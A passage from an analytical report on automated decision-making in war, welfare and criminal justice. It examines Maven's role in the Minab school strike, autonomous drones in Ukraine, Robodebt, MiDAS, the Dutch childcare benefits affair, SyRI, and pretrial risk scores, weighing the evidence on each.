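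The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the database's "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, but the move to a more automated replacement is years behind schedule.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public knows its findings only through unnamed officials, who described an accumulation of small failures. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets, and the intelligence on the site was old. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had dismantled most of the units that assess the risk to civilians, cutting Centcom's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those units reviewed the site. Some Centcom staff also relied too much on Maven, which they expected to flag stale or inconsistent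 information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

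Both accounts can be true if different people saw different screens, but they would call for different remedies. If staff wrongly believed Maven was checking the records, the army needs to train them or build that check. If commanders read a warning and went ahead, a better warning might not have helped.

The UN mission says instead that the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports. A tip about a commander's whereabouts would normally be recent, whereas the officials cited by Bloomberg described an old label on a building. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the attackers knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The White House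 and the State Department reject the report.

None of these accounts shows that AI chose the school or misread a picture of it. The record was wrong years before the war. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day, but the officials' published accounts do not establish whether software or a person moved it up the list. The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had used a faulty method to locate a Yugoslav military office, and their databases did not show the embassy's new address.

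The evidence on Minab supports only the claim that Maven let staff process a wrong record faster, and that some of them may have checked it less carefully because they trusted the system. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. That is too simple if the officials who described the inquiry are right about over-reliance, since people behave differently when they believe a machine is checking their work. It is unknown whether a slower process would have saved the school. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said that the abandoned civilian protection programme would almost certainly have reduced harm over the past year. The officials who described the inquiry were less sure that the programme would have raised questions about this particular site.

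### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine the software mainly steers drones over the last stretch to targets that operators have marked. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, the analyst who commented on the Zaporizhzhia drone, estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

In this arrangement, a person still chooses the target but may be unable to change that decision. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If jamming has cut the link, the operator cannot call off the strike when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

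Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that an operator always orders the final strike, to protect civilians. The other Ukrainian drone companies the outlet spoke to said the same. Matviyuk also said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. That is a practical reason to keep the operator, and probably a more lasting one than a company's promise. He supports reducing human involvement as the software improves, and thinks autonomy already works for large offensives against targets in the open.

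Other companies have made stronger claims. In October 2023 the Ukrainian firm Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out attacks without an operator on a small scale, but outsiders could not confirm this. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate a drone's autonomy when selling it and to understate it when lawyers ask. Specialists who had the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone still had to infer what its software had done.

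An investigator would need the drone's log, its software version and a record of the operator's last command to classify a strike with confidence. The explosion usually destroys the log and the software, and the army that launched the drone keeps the record of the command. As of late 2026, it seems most likely that software often completes an attack on a target that a person has picked, and occasionally picks a target itself within an area that a person has chosen. There is no reliable count of either kind of attack.

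### The argument that machines could spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known humanitarian case for autonomy in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, while a frightened soldier might shoot sooner. It also feels no anger when soldiers on its side are killed, and it lacks the human tendency to interpret new facts to fit expectations, which Arkin thinks contributed to the *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner. He cited an army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten American soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians.

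Arkin did not claim that such machines already existed. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each intended shot against the laws of war and block any that would break them. The machine would have to obey those laws better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and he has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they meet that standard. This is a reasonable test, since no human army has met the stricter standard of never killing a civilian.

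Autonomy can reduce harm only if the machine can recognise civilians under battlefield conditions. The public figures are discouraging but old. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. An experimental US Air Force program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. Arkin's argument depends on machines holding their fire, which a machine that confident would rarely do. Newer software is probably much better, but the armies that use it have not published comparable tests.

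Commanders also have to give the machine rules at least as strict as those for soldiers. A software governor enforcing the reported Gaza rule, which allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, would approve every strike within that limit, with no soldier involved who might hesitate.

Software that reduces civilian deaths per strike can still increase total deaths if it makes strikes easier to carry out. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 400 in total. If software halves the average to 0.2 but also enables the army to carry out 3,000 strikes, 600 civilians die. More strikes might end the war sooner, but that claim needs separate evidence.

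The Minab strike shows the limits of Arkin's argument about emotion. The missile crews fired accurately at the location they had been given, and nobody has suggested that they were angry or afraid. An ethical governor using the same database would probably have permitted the strike.

The same case is also good evidence for using more software to check targets. The school had a website and was active on social media, so a program that compared the target list with public sources might have caught the error in seconds. Some targeting experts want an automatic check like this that would send anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies, but gives no numbers. This use of software is easier to support than autonomous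 attack because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

### Data that would test it

A raw comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without the software would be misleading. Lavender reportedly identified junior suspects, whom the army bombed at home with cheaper, unguided weapons. Those strikes would kill more civilians than attacks on isolated bunkers even if Lavender had made no mistakes. A fair comparison would match strikes by type of target, weapon, density of the surrounding population and the number of civilian deaths the rules allowed. It would also have to include strikes that people or software called off, which a count of completed strikes would miss.

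Rare disasters also make the average number of deaths per strike hard to estimate. In a campaign of 1,000 strikes, one error that kills 150 people raises that average by 0.15. If each strike has a one in 1,000 chance of such an error, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the campaign will have none. An army could therefore report a clean record for a system that will destroy a school in its next campaign. Researchers would need data on many thousands of comparable strikes, preferably from several wars.

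Groups such as Airwars count civilian deaths strike by strike, but they cannot see how an army chose each target. Armies have that information but often lack a careful count of the dead. Until someone combines the two kinds of record, neither Arkin's supporters nor his critics can show that they are right about a war in progress. In the meantime, an army could adapt the planted-error test for welfare reviewers. It could put known schools and clinics with out-of-date military labels on a practice target list, then compare how many the staff catch with and without the software.

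### Prior debate in each country

In 2021, before the public knew about Israel's Lavender system, *The Human–Machine Team* set out a vision of war with AI. Its author, who used a pseudonym, was the head of a secret Israeli intelligence unit, according to The Conversation. Readers could debate the book, but they did not know that its author was in a position to carry out its ideas. No vote or public hearing on Lavender before its use has come to light. Sania and colleagues, who include Lavender among their six cases, find that systems run by military and security institutions often face no formal oversight.

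Americans have argued about Maven since at least 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on an early version. Congress has also funded it. But the public argument about its use in Iran came only after it had been used there. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The same month, long before the Minab inquiry was complete, the deputy defence secretary signed a memo making Maven an official programme for all the armed services. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change.

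Senators tried in June to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), and lawmakers demanded them again in July. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). There was no known release by early December, so Americans appear to have voted without seeing the report.

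Ukraine's government has been more open about where it is heading. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukrainians could object to that statement, but martial law has prevented national elections since Russia's full-scale invasion, and there is no publicly known parliamentary vote on whether drones may choose their own targets.

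## Automated debt and fraud decisions in welfare

Courts and public inquiries have examined failed welfare systems far more closely than anyone outside the armies has examined Lavender or Maven. The fullest record concerns Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients from 2015 to 2019. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. In its overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission calls the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

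### How Robodebt got through Cabinet

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which made the payments, had for years compared the income recipients declared with the annual figures employers gave the tax office. When the two differed, an officer opened the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment looked most likely.

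In 2014 DHS officials designed a cheaper process. The department would send recipients the annual figure and ask them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or could not disprove the figure, the program would spread the income evenly over the fortnights, treat any resulting overpayment as a debt and add a 10 per cent penalty. Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

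The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the policy, asked its own lawyers about the idea and, according to the Australian law magazine LSJ, received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". A minute to ministers the following February warned that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the changes.

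Within two weeks, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March. In the May budget, the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package that included the plan and a crackdown on fraud.

Parliament therefore never voted on averaging. A bill to permit it would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier, and the commission thought Parliament and the public would have resisted. The budget was public and elected ministers could have refused the plan, but Cabinet lacked the most important fact about it.

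### A false debt, step by step

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. She declares all her income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

The size of a false debt depends on the benefit rules. A simplified benefit might pay A$600 a fortnight, less 60 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. A recipient with no income is entitled to the full A$600 and owes nothing. If she is wrongly recorded as earning A$1,000 a fortnight, her calculated benefit falls by 0.6 × A$850, or A$510. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$6,630, which a 10% penalty raises to A$7,293.

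Suppose a man claims the same benefit for 13 fortnights while secretly earning A$2,000 in each, then spends the rest of the year neither working nor claiming. His employer also reports A$26,000. He owes the whole A$7,800 he received, but the program calculates the same A$6,630 debt for him as for the woman, because an annual total cannot show who was working while on benefits.

Averaging is accurate if income is steady, or if the employer's dates match the time the person worked. But employers did not have to report any period more precise than the financial year, and many people on benefits have irregular work. The errors therefore fell most heavily on people who moved in and out of jobs, whom income support is meant to help.

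Recipients could correct the figure only if they knew about it and had the evidence. DHS asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Its staff left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients contacted DHS. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through it.

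*Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each.

### Five years of ignored warnings

From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week, the same number of files that officers had once reviewed in a year. By January newspapers had reported many wrong debts and a young man's suicide. DHS paused the system that month, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry.

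DSS gave the Ombudsman a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials produced the 2014 opinion with an untrue explanation that DHS had since changed the process to address the concerns raised in it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. The system resumed, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years.

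Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. DHS could have appealed if it thought the tribunal was wrong, but instead it corrected those debts and kept averaging other recipients' income. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had worked. In August 2018 an outside law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but nobody finalised the opinion or acted on it.

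Two Federal Court cases forced the government to respond. Madeleine Masterton brought the first, and DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato brought the second. DHS had sent letters about a debt of A$2,754 to her old address and then seized her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. Her lawyers told the court that the department used its powers to get information from her employer only after she sued.

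In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone on 19 November, two weeks before the scheduled Amato hearing (Victoria Legal Aid, *Two weeks before legal challenge Australian Government rewinds robo-debt*, 2019). On 27 November, with both sides' agreement, the court made orders that the decision to raise Amato's debt was wrong. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

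### Compensation and reform in Australia

The first class action represented about 648,000 people and ended in 2021 with a settlement of A$112 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Lawyers for the group appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the royal commission had reported. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement requiring the government to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS.

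About 125,000 people registered, for an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings promised in the 2015 budget. The Department of Social Services expects the first payments before the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). Lawyers and funders are still disputing their own payments, and in August the litigation funder appealed over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

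Holding individuals responsible has taken even longer. In March 2026 the anti-corruption body found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The body found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or the three other officials the royal commission had referred. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be referred to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

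The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Two of them would require every new proposal to Cabinet to state whether it needs a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that point. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and dealing with the Ombudsman. These changes address the deceptions of 2015 and 2017 quite directly.

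The royal commission's recommendations on software are softer, asking the government only to "consider" a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It said more firmly that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to check. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud, a more serious matter than asking them to repay money. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases MiDAS also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt averaged a year's earnings. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked, and could treat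 a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state could then demand repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times its value, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that the agency had reviewed these cases and found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. It also found that 44 per cent of another 22,589 findings, which had involved staff at some stage, were wrong, bringing the total to about 44,000 false findings. An often-quoted figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 fully automated cases.

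The difference between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that even limited human involvement helped, but staff may have handled easier or stronger cases, so the difference does not show how much their involvement helped. An error rate of 44 per cent is still terrible for accusations of fraud, which supports Green's warning that having a person in the process can make a bad system look safe.

Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated findings that August. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. A US$20 million settlement followed, and a judge approved it in 2024.

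### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros each. Under its reading of the law, a parent who could not prove she had paid a small share of the costs could lose the entire year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, accepted this reading for years. After a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian gangs, the authority also pursued organised fraud aggressively and stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency.

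Software had a narrower role. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning risk model to score benefit applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, even though the applicant's nationality could have contributed to the score.

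The model was only one cause of the affair. In the best-known cases, human investigators suspected a childminding agency and then pursued its customers, and the debts were so large because of the repayment rule. The model directed more of this scrutiny at people without Dutch nationality.

A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. They receive at least €30,000 each and can claim more for larger losses, but the claims process has dragged on for years.

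### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate Dutch system that let public bodies combine records on tax, benefits, housing, debts and much else to identify people who might be committing fraud. Unlike Robodebt, it had authorisation in a statute passed by parliament. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers challenged that statute in court.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled for the claimants under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right for a legitimate reason if the interference is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that preventing welfare fraud was a legitimate reason and that a SyRI report did not itself impose a penalty, but it held that being reported as a risk still significantly affected a person's private life.

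The court ruled against SyRI mainly because of its secrecy. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. Without this information, the court could not check how the model reached its results or whether it was biased. Bias was a serious concern because authorities had used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. The law did not require anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them, so they could not easily challenge a mistake. The court concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between fraud prevention and privacy, and declared the SyRI provisions non-binding.

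The judges neither found that SyRI had actually discriminated nor prohibited risk scoring in welfare, so the ruling was narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. Their reasoning requires the state to make a system open enough for someone else to test. The government reasonably feared that disclosing some details, such as the exact threshold for an investigation, would help people game the system, but this did not justify leaving judges unable to assess the model at all. The state did not appeal.

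### From first warning to halt

The table measures the time from the earliest firmly dated warning about legality, whether from a lawyer, an official body or a lawsuit, to the end of the disputed practice, even if refunds took much longer. For the Dutch childcare affair, it covers the repayment rule because that rule caused the largest debts.

| System | First dated warning | Halt | Time | What triggered the halt |
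|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Advice to DSS, November 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years | The Amato case and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| MiDAS | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | August 2015 | 4 months | The lawsuit, which was still pending |
| Dutch childcare repayments | A tax authority lawyer's memo, March 2017 | October 2019 | 2 years 7 months | New rulings by the Council of State |
| SyRI | Critical advice from the Council of State, 2014 | February 2020 | More than 5 years | The judgment in The Hague |

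The delay for MiDAS looks short because it is measured from the federal suit, which was filed after the system had been making automated findings for 18 months. Lawyers for claimants had already encountered wrongful accusations by then. Robodebt's delay is measured from a warning given before the scheme had raised any debts. It would be just under three years if measured from the public outcry of December 2016.

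Litigation helped end all four systems, but courts were not always a good safeguard. The Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing repayments for years before stopping them. Four scandals also cannot show how long agencies usually take to respond to a warning, because a system that officials quietly correct after a month does not become a scandal.

### Would clerks have done the same?

Defenders of automation argue that bad law and bad policy caused these disasters, and that software only carried them out. Robodebt is an unusually direct test of this claim, because clerks also applied its rule. The 2015 version, which Services Australia calls the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", relied on staff instead of the online platform, but still raised debts from the employer's annual figure when nobody replied. A clerk who divides an annual income of A$26,000 by 26 fortnights gets the same A$1,000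 as the software, and so raises the same false debt.

An older Australian practice also supports the objection. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2023 that the welfare agency had unlawfully spread earnings from payslips across different benefit fortnights from at least 2003 until 2020. This error was separate from Robodebt's, usually much smaller in each case, and began long before Robodebt's automation. In 2025 Parliament voted openly to validate the method retrospectively, whereas ministers had avoided that kind of vote on a legal problem in 2015.

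A government determined to use the rule could have afforded to have clerks apply it by hand, though the number of cases is the usual objection. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken officers more than 43 years at 20,000 a year, a pace that allowed for proper investigation. If a clerk only had to divide an annual figure and send a letter, and could do four cases an hour, about 135 full-time clerks could have finished in a year.

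Automation mattered more before and after the calculation than in the calculation itself. The predicted savings depended on removing staff from the process, so without automation ministers might never have seen such an attractive proposal. The online system also added mistakes, deleting income that people had already declared and counting some earnings twice when employers' names did not match. If 135 clerks had been answering telephones, they would have heard the same complaint all day. They might have ignored it, as senior officials did, but the complaints would at least have reached people who could see the files.

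The objection is therefore right about the source of most of the false debts, which weakens the hope that technical audits will prevent another Robodebt. An auditor who checked only whether the program followed its specification would have caught the double counting but approved the averaging.

### Automation that pays people

Some welfare automation has a good record, mostly where it gives people money or services. American schools match pupils' names with food assistance records and provide free meals without asking parents to apply. US Department of Agriculture studies have found fewer mistakes among these children than among those whose parents filled in forms. The match relies on an eligibility decision that another agency has already made, and a mistaken match usually means that the state provides free lunches to a child who doesn't qualify.

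Better data can also make debt checks safer. Since December 2020 Australia has counted employment income when the employer pays it, and Services Australia can use payroll reports that employers send the tax office each payday. For the woman in the example, those reports would show 13 payments followed by none.

During the pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used a machine-learning model to choose poor people for emergency cash from patterns in their mobile phone use. Emily Aiken and colleagues evaluated it in *Nature* in 2022. The model reduced the wrongful exclusion of poor people by 4 to 21 per cent compared with the geographical methods the government had considered, but would have increased it by 9 to 35 per cent compared with a full register of households' circumstances, which Togo did not have. Missing an emergency payment can be disastrous for a poor family, so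 even a system that only distributes aid needs a working appeals process.

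## Risk scores and face recognition in policing and courts

A risk score is harder to check than a welfare debt, which an investigator can compare with old payslips. The score estimates what a person will do, and the decision it informs can prevent anyone from checking that estimate. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether he would have come to court if released.

### From past cases to a recommendation

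Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and whether to require a deposit first, known as cash bail. The main risks are that the defendant will miss court dates or commit a crime in the meantime. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that these hearings last two to five minutes, which makes a quick summary of the defendant's record appealing.

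To build a score, statisticians collect old cases in which the defendant went free before trial, and record what the court could have known at the time and whether the defendant later missed court or police arrested him again. They use a statistical model to estimate how strongly each fact correlated with a bad outcome, then turn these estimates into points. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, counts age and eight facts from the criminal record but not race or gender. In its published scoring for new arrests, a pending charge adds 3 points, being under 23 adds 2, and a misdemeanour conviction and a recently missed court date add 1 each. A 21-year-old with all four gets 7 of the 13 possible points, which a table converts to 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. A 40-year-old with the same record gets 5 points, which converts to 4.

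A county then needs a threshold at which the recommendation changes from release to cash bail, and it cannot set one from past data alone. Suppose officials consider cash bail one fifth as bad as a new crime. If bail always prevented the crime, it would be worth imposing on anyone whose risk was above 20 per cent. If it prevented only half the crimes, the threshold would be 40 per cent. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that ordinary risk scores estimate only what happens without intervention, so a judge cannot tell from the score whether bail would lower the risk.

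### Two kinds of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, about 45 per cent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The supplier, then called Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were broadly accurate.

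The next table shows how that can happen. Half of the people in group A and one fifth of those in group B will be arrested again if released. In each group, the score detects 60 per cent of the people who will be arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defendants heading for a new arrest | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| False flags | 200 | 80 |
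| Share of flags correct | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, since it is right 60 per cent of the time. But a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. The formula for welfare flags explains the gap. Let *p* again be the share of true cases, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, and let *v* be the share of flags that are correct. Rearranging gives:

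*f* = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *s* and *v* are the same for both groups, *f* must be higher in the group with the higher *p*, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or detects nobody. A county could set a higher threshold for group A, but then two people with the same estimated risk would get different recommendations because of their group.

Neither measure is obviously right. A judge needs a flag to indicate the same risk for every defendant, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about his chance of being wrongly flagged. The base rates are also suspect because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a score can be equally "accurate" for both groups while reproducing that difference. The conflict between the measures would matter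 less if flagged defendants were sent a text reminder of their next court date instead of being jailed.

### The promise of better predictions

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known case for risk scores in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used data on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they used the fact that some judges released many more people than others while handling similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to select the riskiest for jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results with that judge's.

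They estimated that the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. This is good evidence that judges often misjudge risk, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a courtroom, because in the simulation the algorithm made the decisions itself.

In January 2017 New Jersey almost abolished cash bail and began using the PSA statewide. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44 per cent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, while the state judiciary found only small changes in new charges and court attendance. But part of the fall came before the law took effect, and the same reform gave prosecutors deadlines and created a service to supervise people after release, neither of which requires a score. Butcher, Cissner and Jensen (2026) studied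 New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, where the score's contribution is similarly hard to isolate because the PSA arrived alongside diversion programmes and other jail reforms.

### What judges did with the scores

In June 2011, Kentucky judges, who already had risk scores, began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. If they had always followed it, the release rate for those defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that releases rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose somewhat.

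Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same change but measured bail decisions instead of eventual release. Decisions without money bail became 10 to 15 percentage points more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, a relative increase of about 50 per cent. Judges had the same scores before and after the change, so new information cannot explain the increase. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The same incentive leads welfare officials to confirm doubtful flags, but here it kept people out of jail.

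Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow lenient recommendations, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) reports that a risk assessment policy in a large Texas county increased release without a financial bond by 6.5 per cent and reduced detention by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

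*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of the PSA, which ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks numbered cases in order of arrival, and the court official deciding on bail saw the PSA only if the number was even. In early data on 1,891 people, officials released 74 per cent without cash bail when they had the PSA and 75 per cent when they did not.

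In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the interim data and found no significant improvement in the accuracy of decisions. Officials departed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and about 25 per cent when they had. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a crime.

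Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarised the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 per cent avoided cash bail when officials had the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when they did not. But 28 per cent in the PSA group and 27 per cent in the other group were later involved in new criminal activity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Court attendance, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

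Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the PSA did not distinguish risk well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at similar rates. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) also had doubts about this score and advised the county to limit its use.

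The other explanation is that cash bail itself had little effect, so a score that informed bail decisions could do little good. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave without cash bail but not with it. At that rate, changing 13 decisions in 100, as the PSA did at a score of 5, would change the outcome in fewer than one case in 100.

The latest evaluation, which Imai and colleagues published in June 2026, covers 9,855 cases from a randomised trial in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from files, without a hearing or lawyers. They imposed cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7 per cent of all cases without the PSA and 46.1 per cent with it. Among cases with a release recommendation, the rates were about 80 and 72 per cent. The PSA therefore made judges more lenient, but they still rejected most of its release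 recommendations.

The same instrument's recommendations were therefore harsher than officials' decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah, partly because each place converts the scores into recommendations by its own rules. A law requiring judges to follow the recommendations would probably have put more people on cash bail in Dane County and far fewer in Utah. Imai and colleagues find that whether the Utah judges' decisions improved depends on how much harm cash bail is assumed to do compared with a new crime. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) note in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that most jurisdictions offer the recommendations only as advice. Courts have therefore rarely tested whether the large gains in the New York simulation would occur in practice.

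### Chicago's list of likely victims and shooters

Police have also used scores to choose whom to watch before any new arrest. In 2013 Chicago's police department began a pilot of its Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people with the highest predicted risk of being involved in a shooting. The model used arrest records, especially arrests alongside people who later became murder victims. This approach was plausible because murder victims and killers often belong to the same small networks. The city hoped to offer those listed help as well as warnings.

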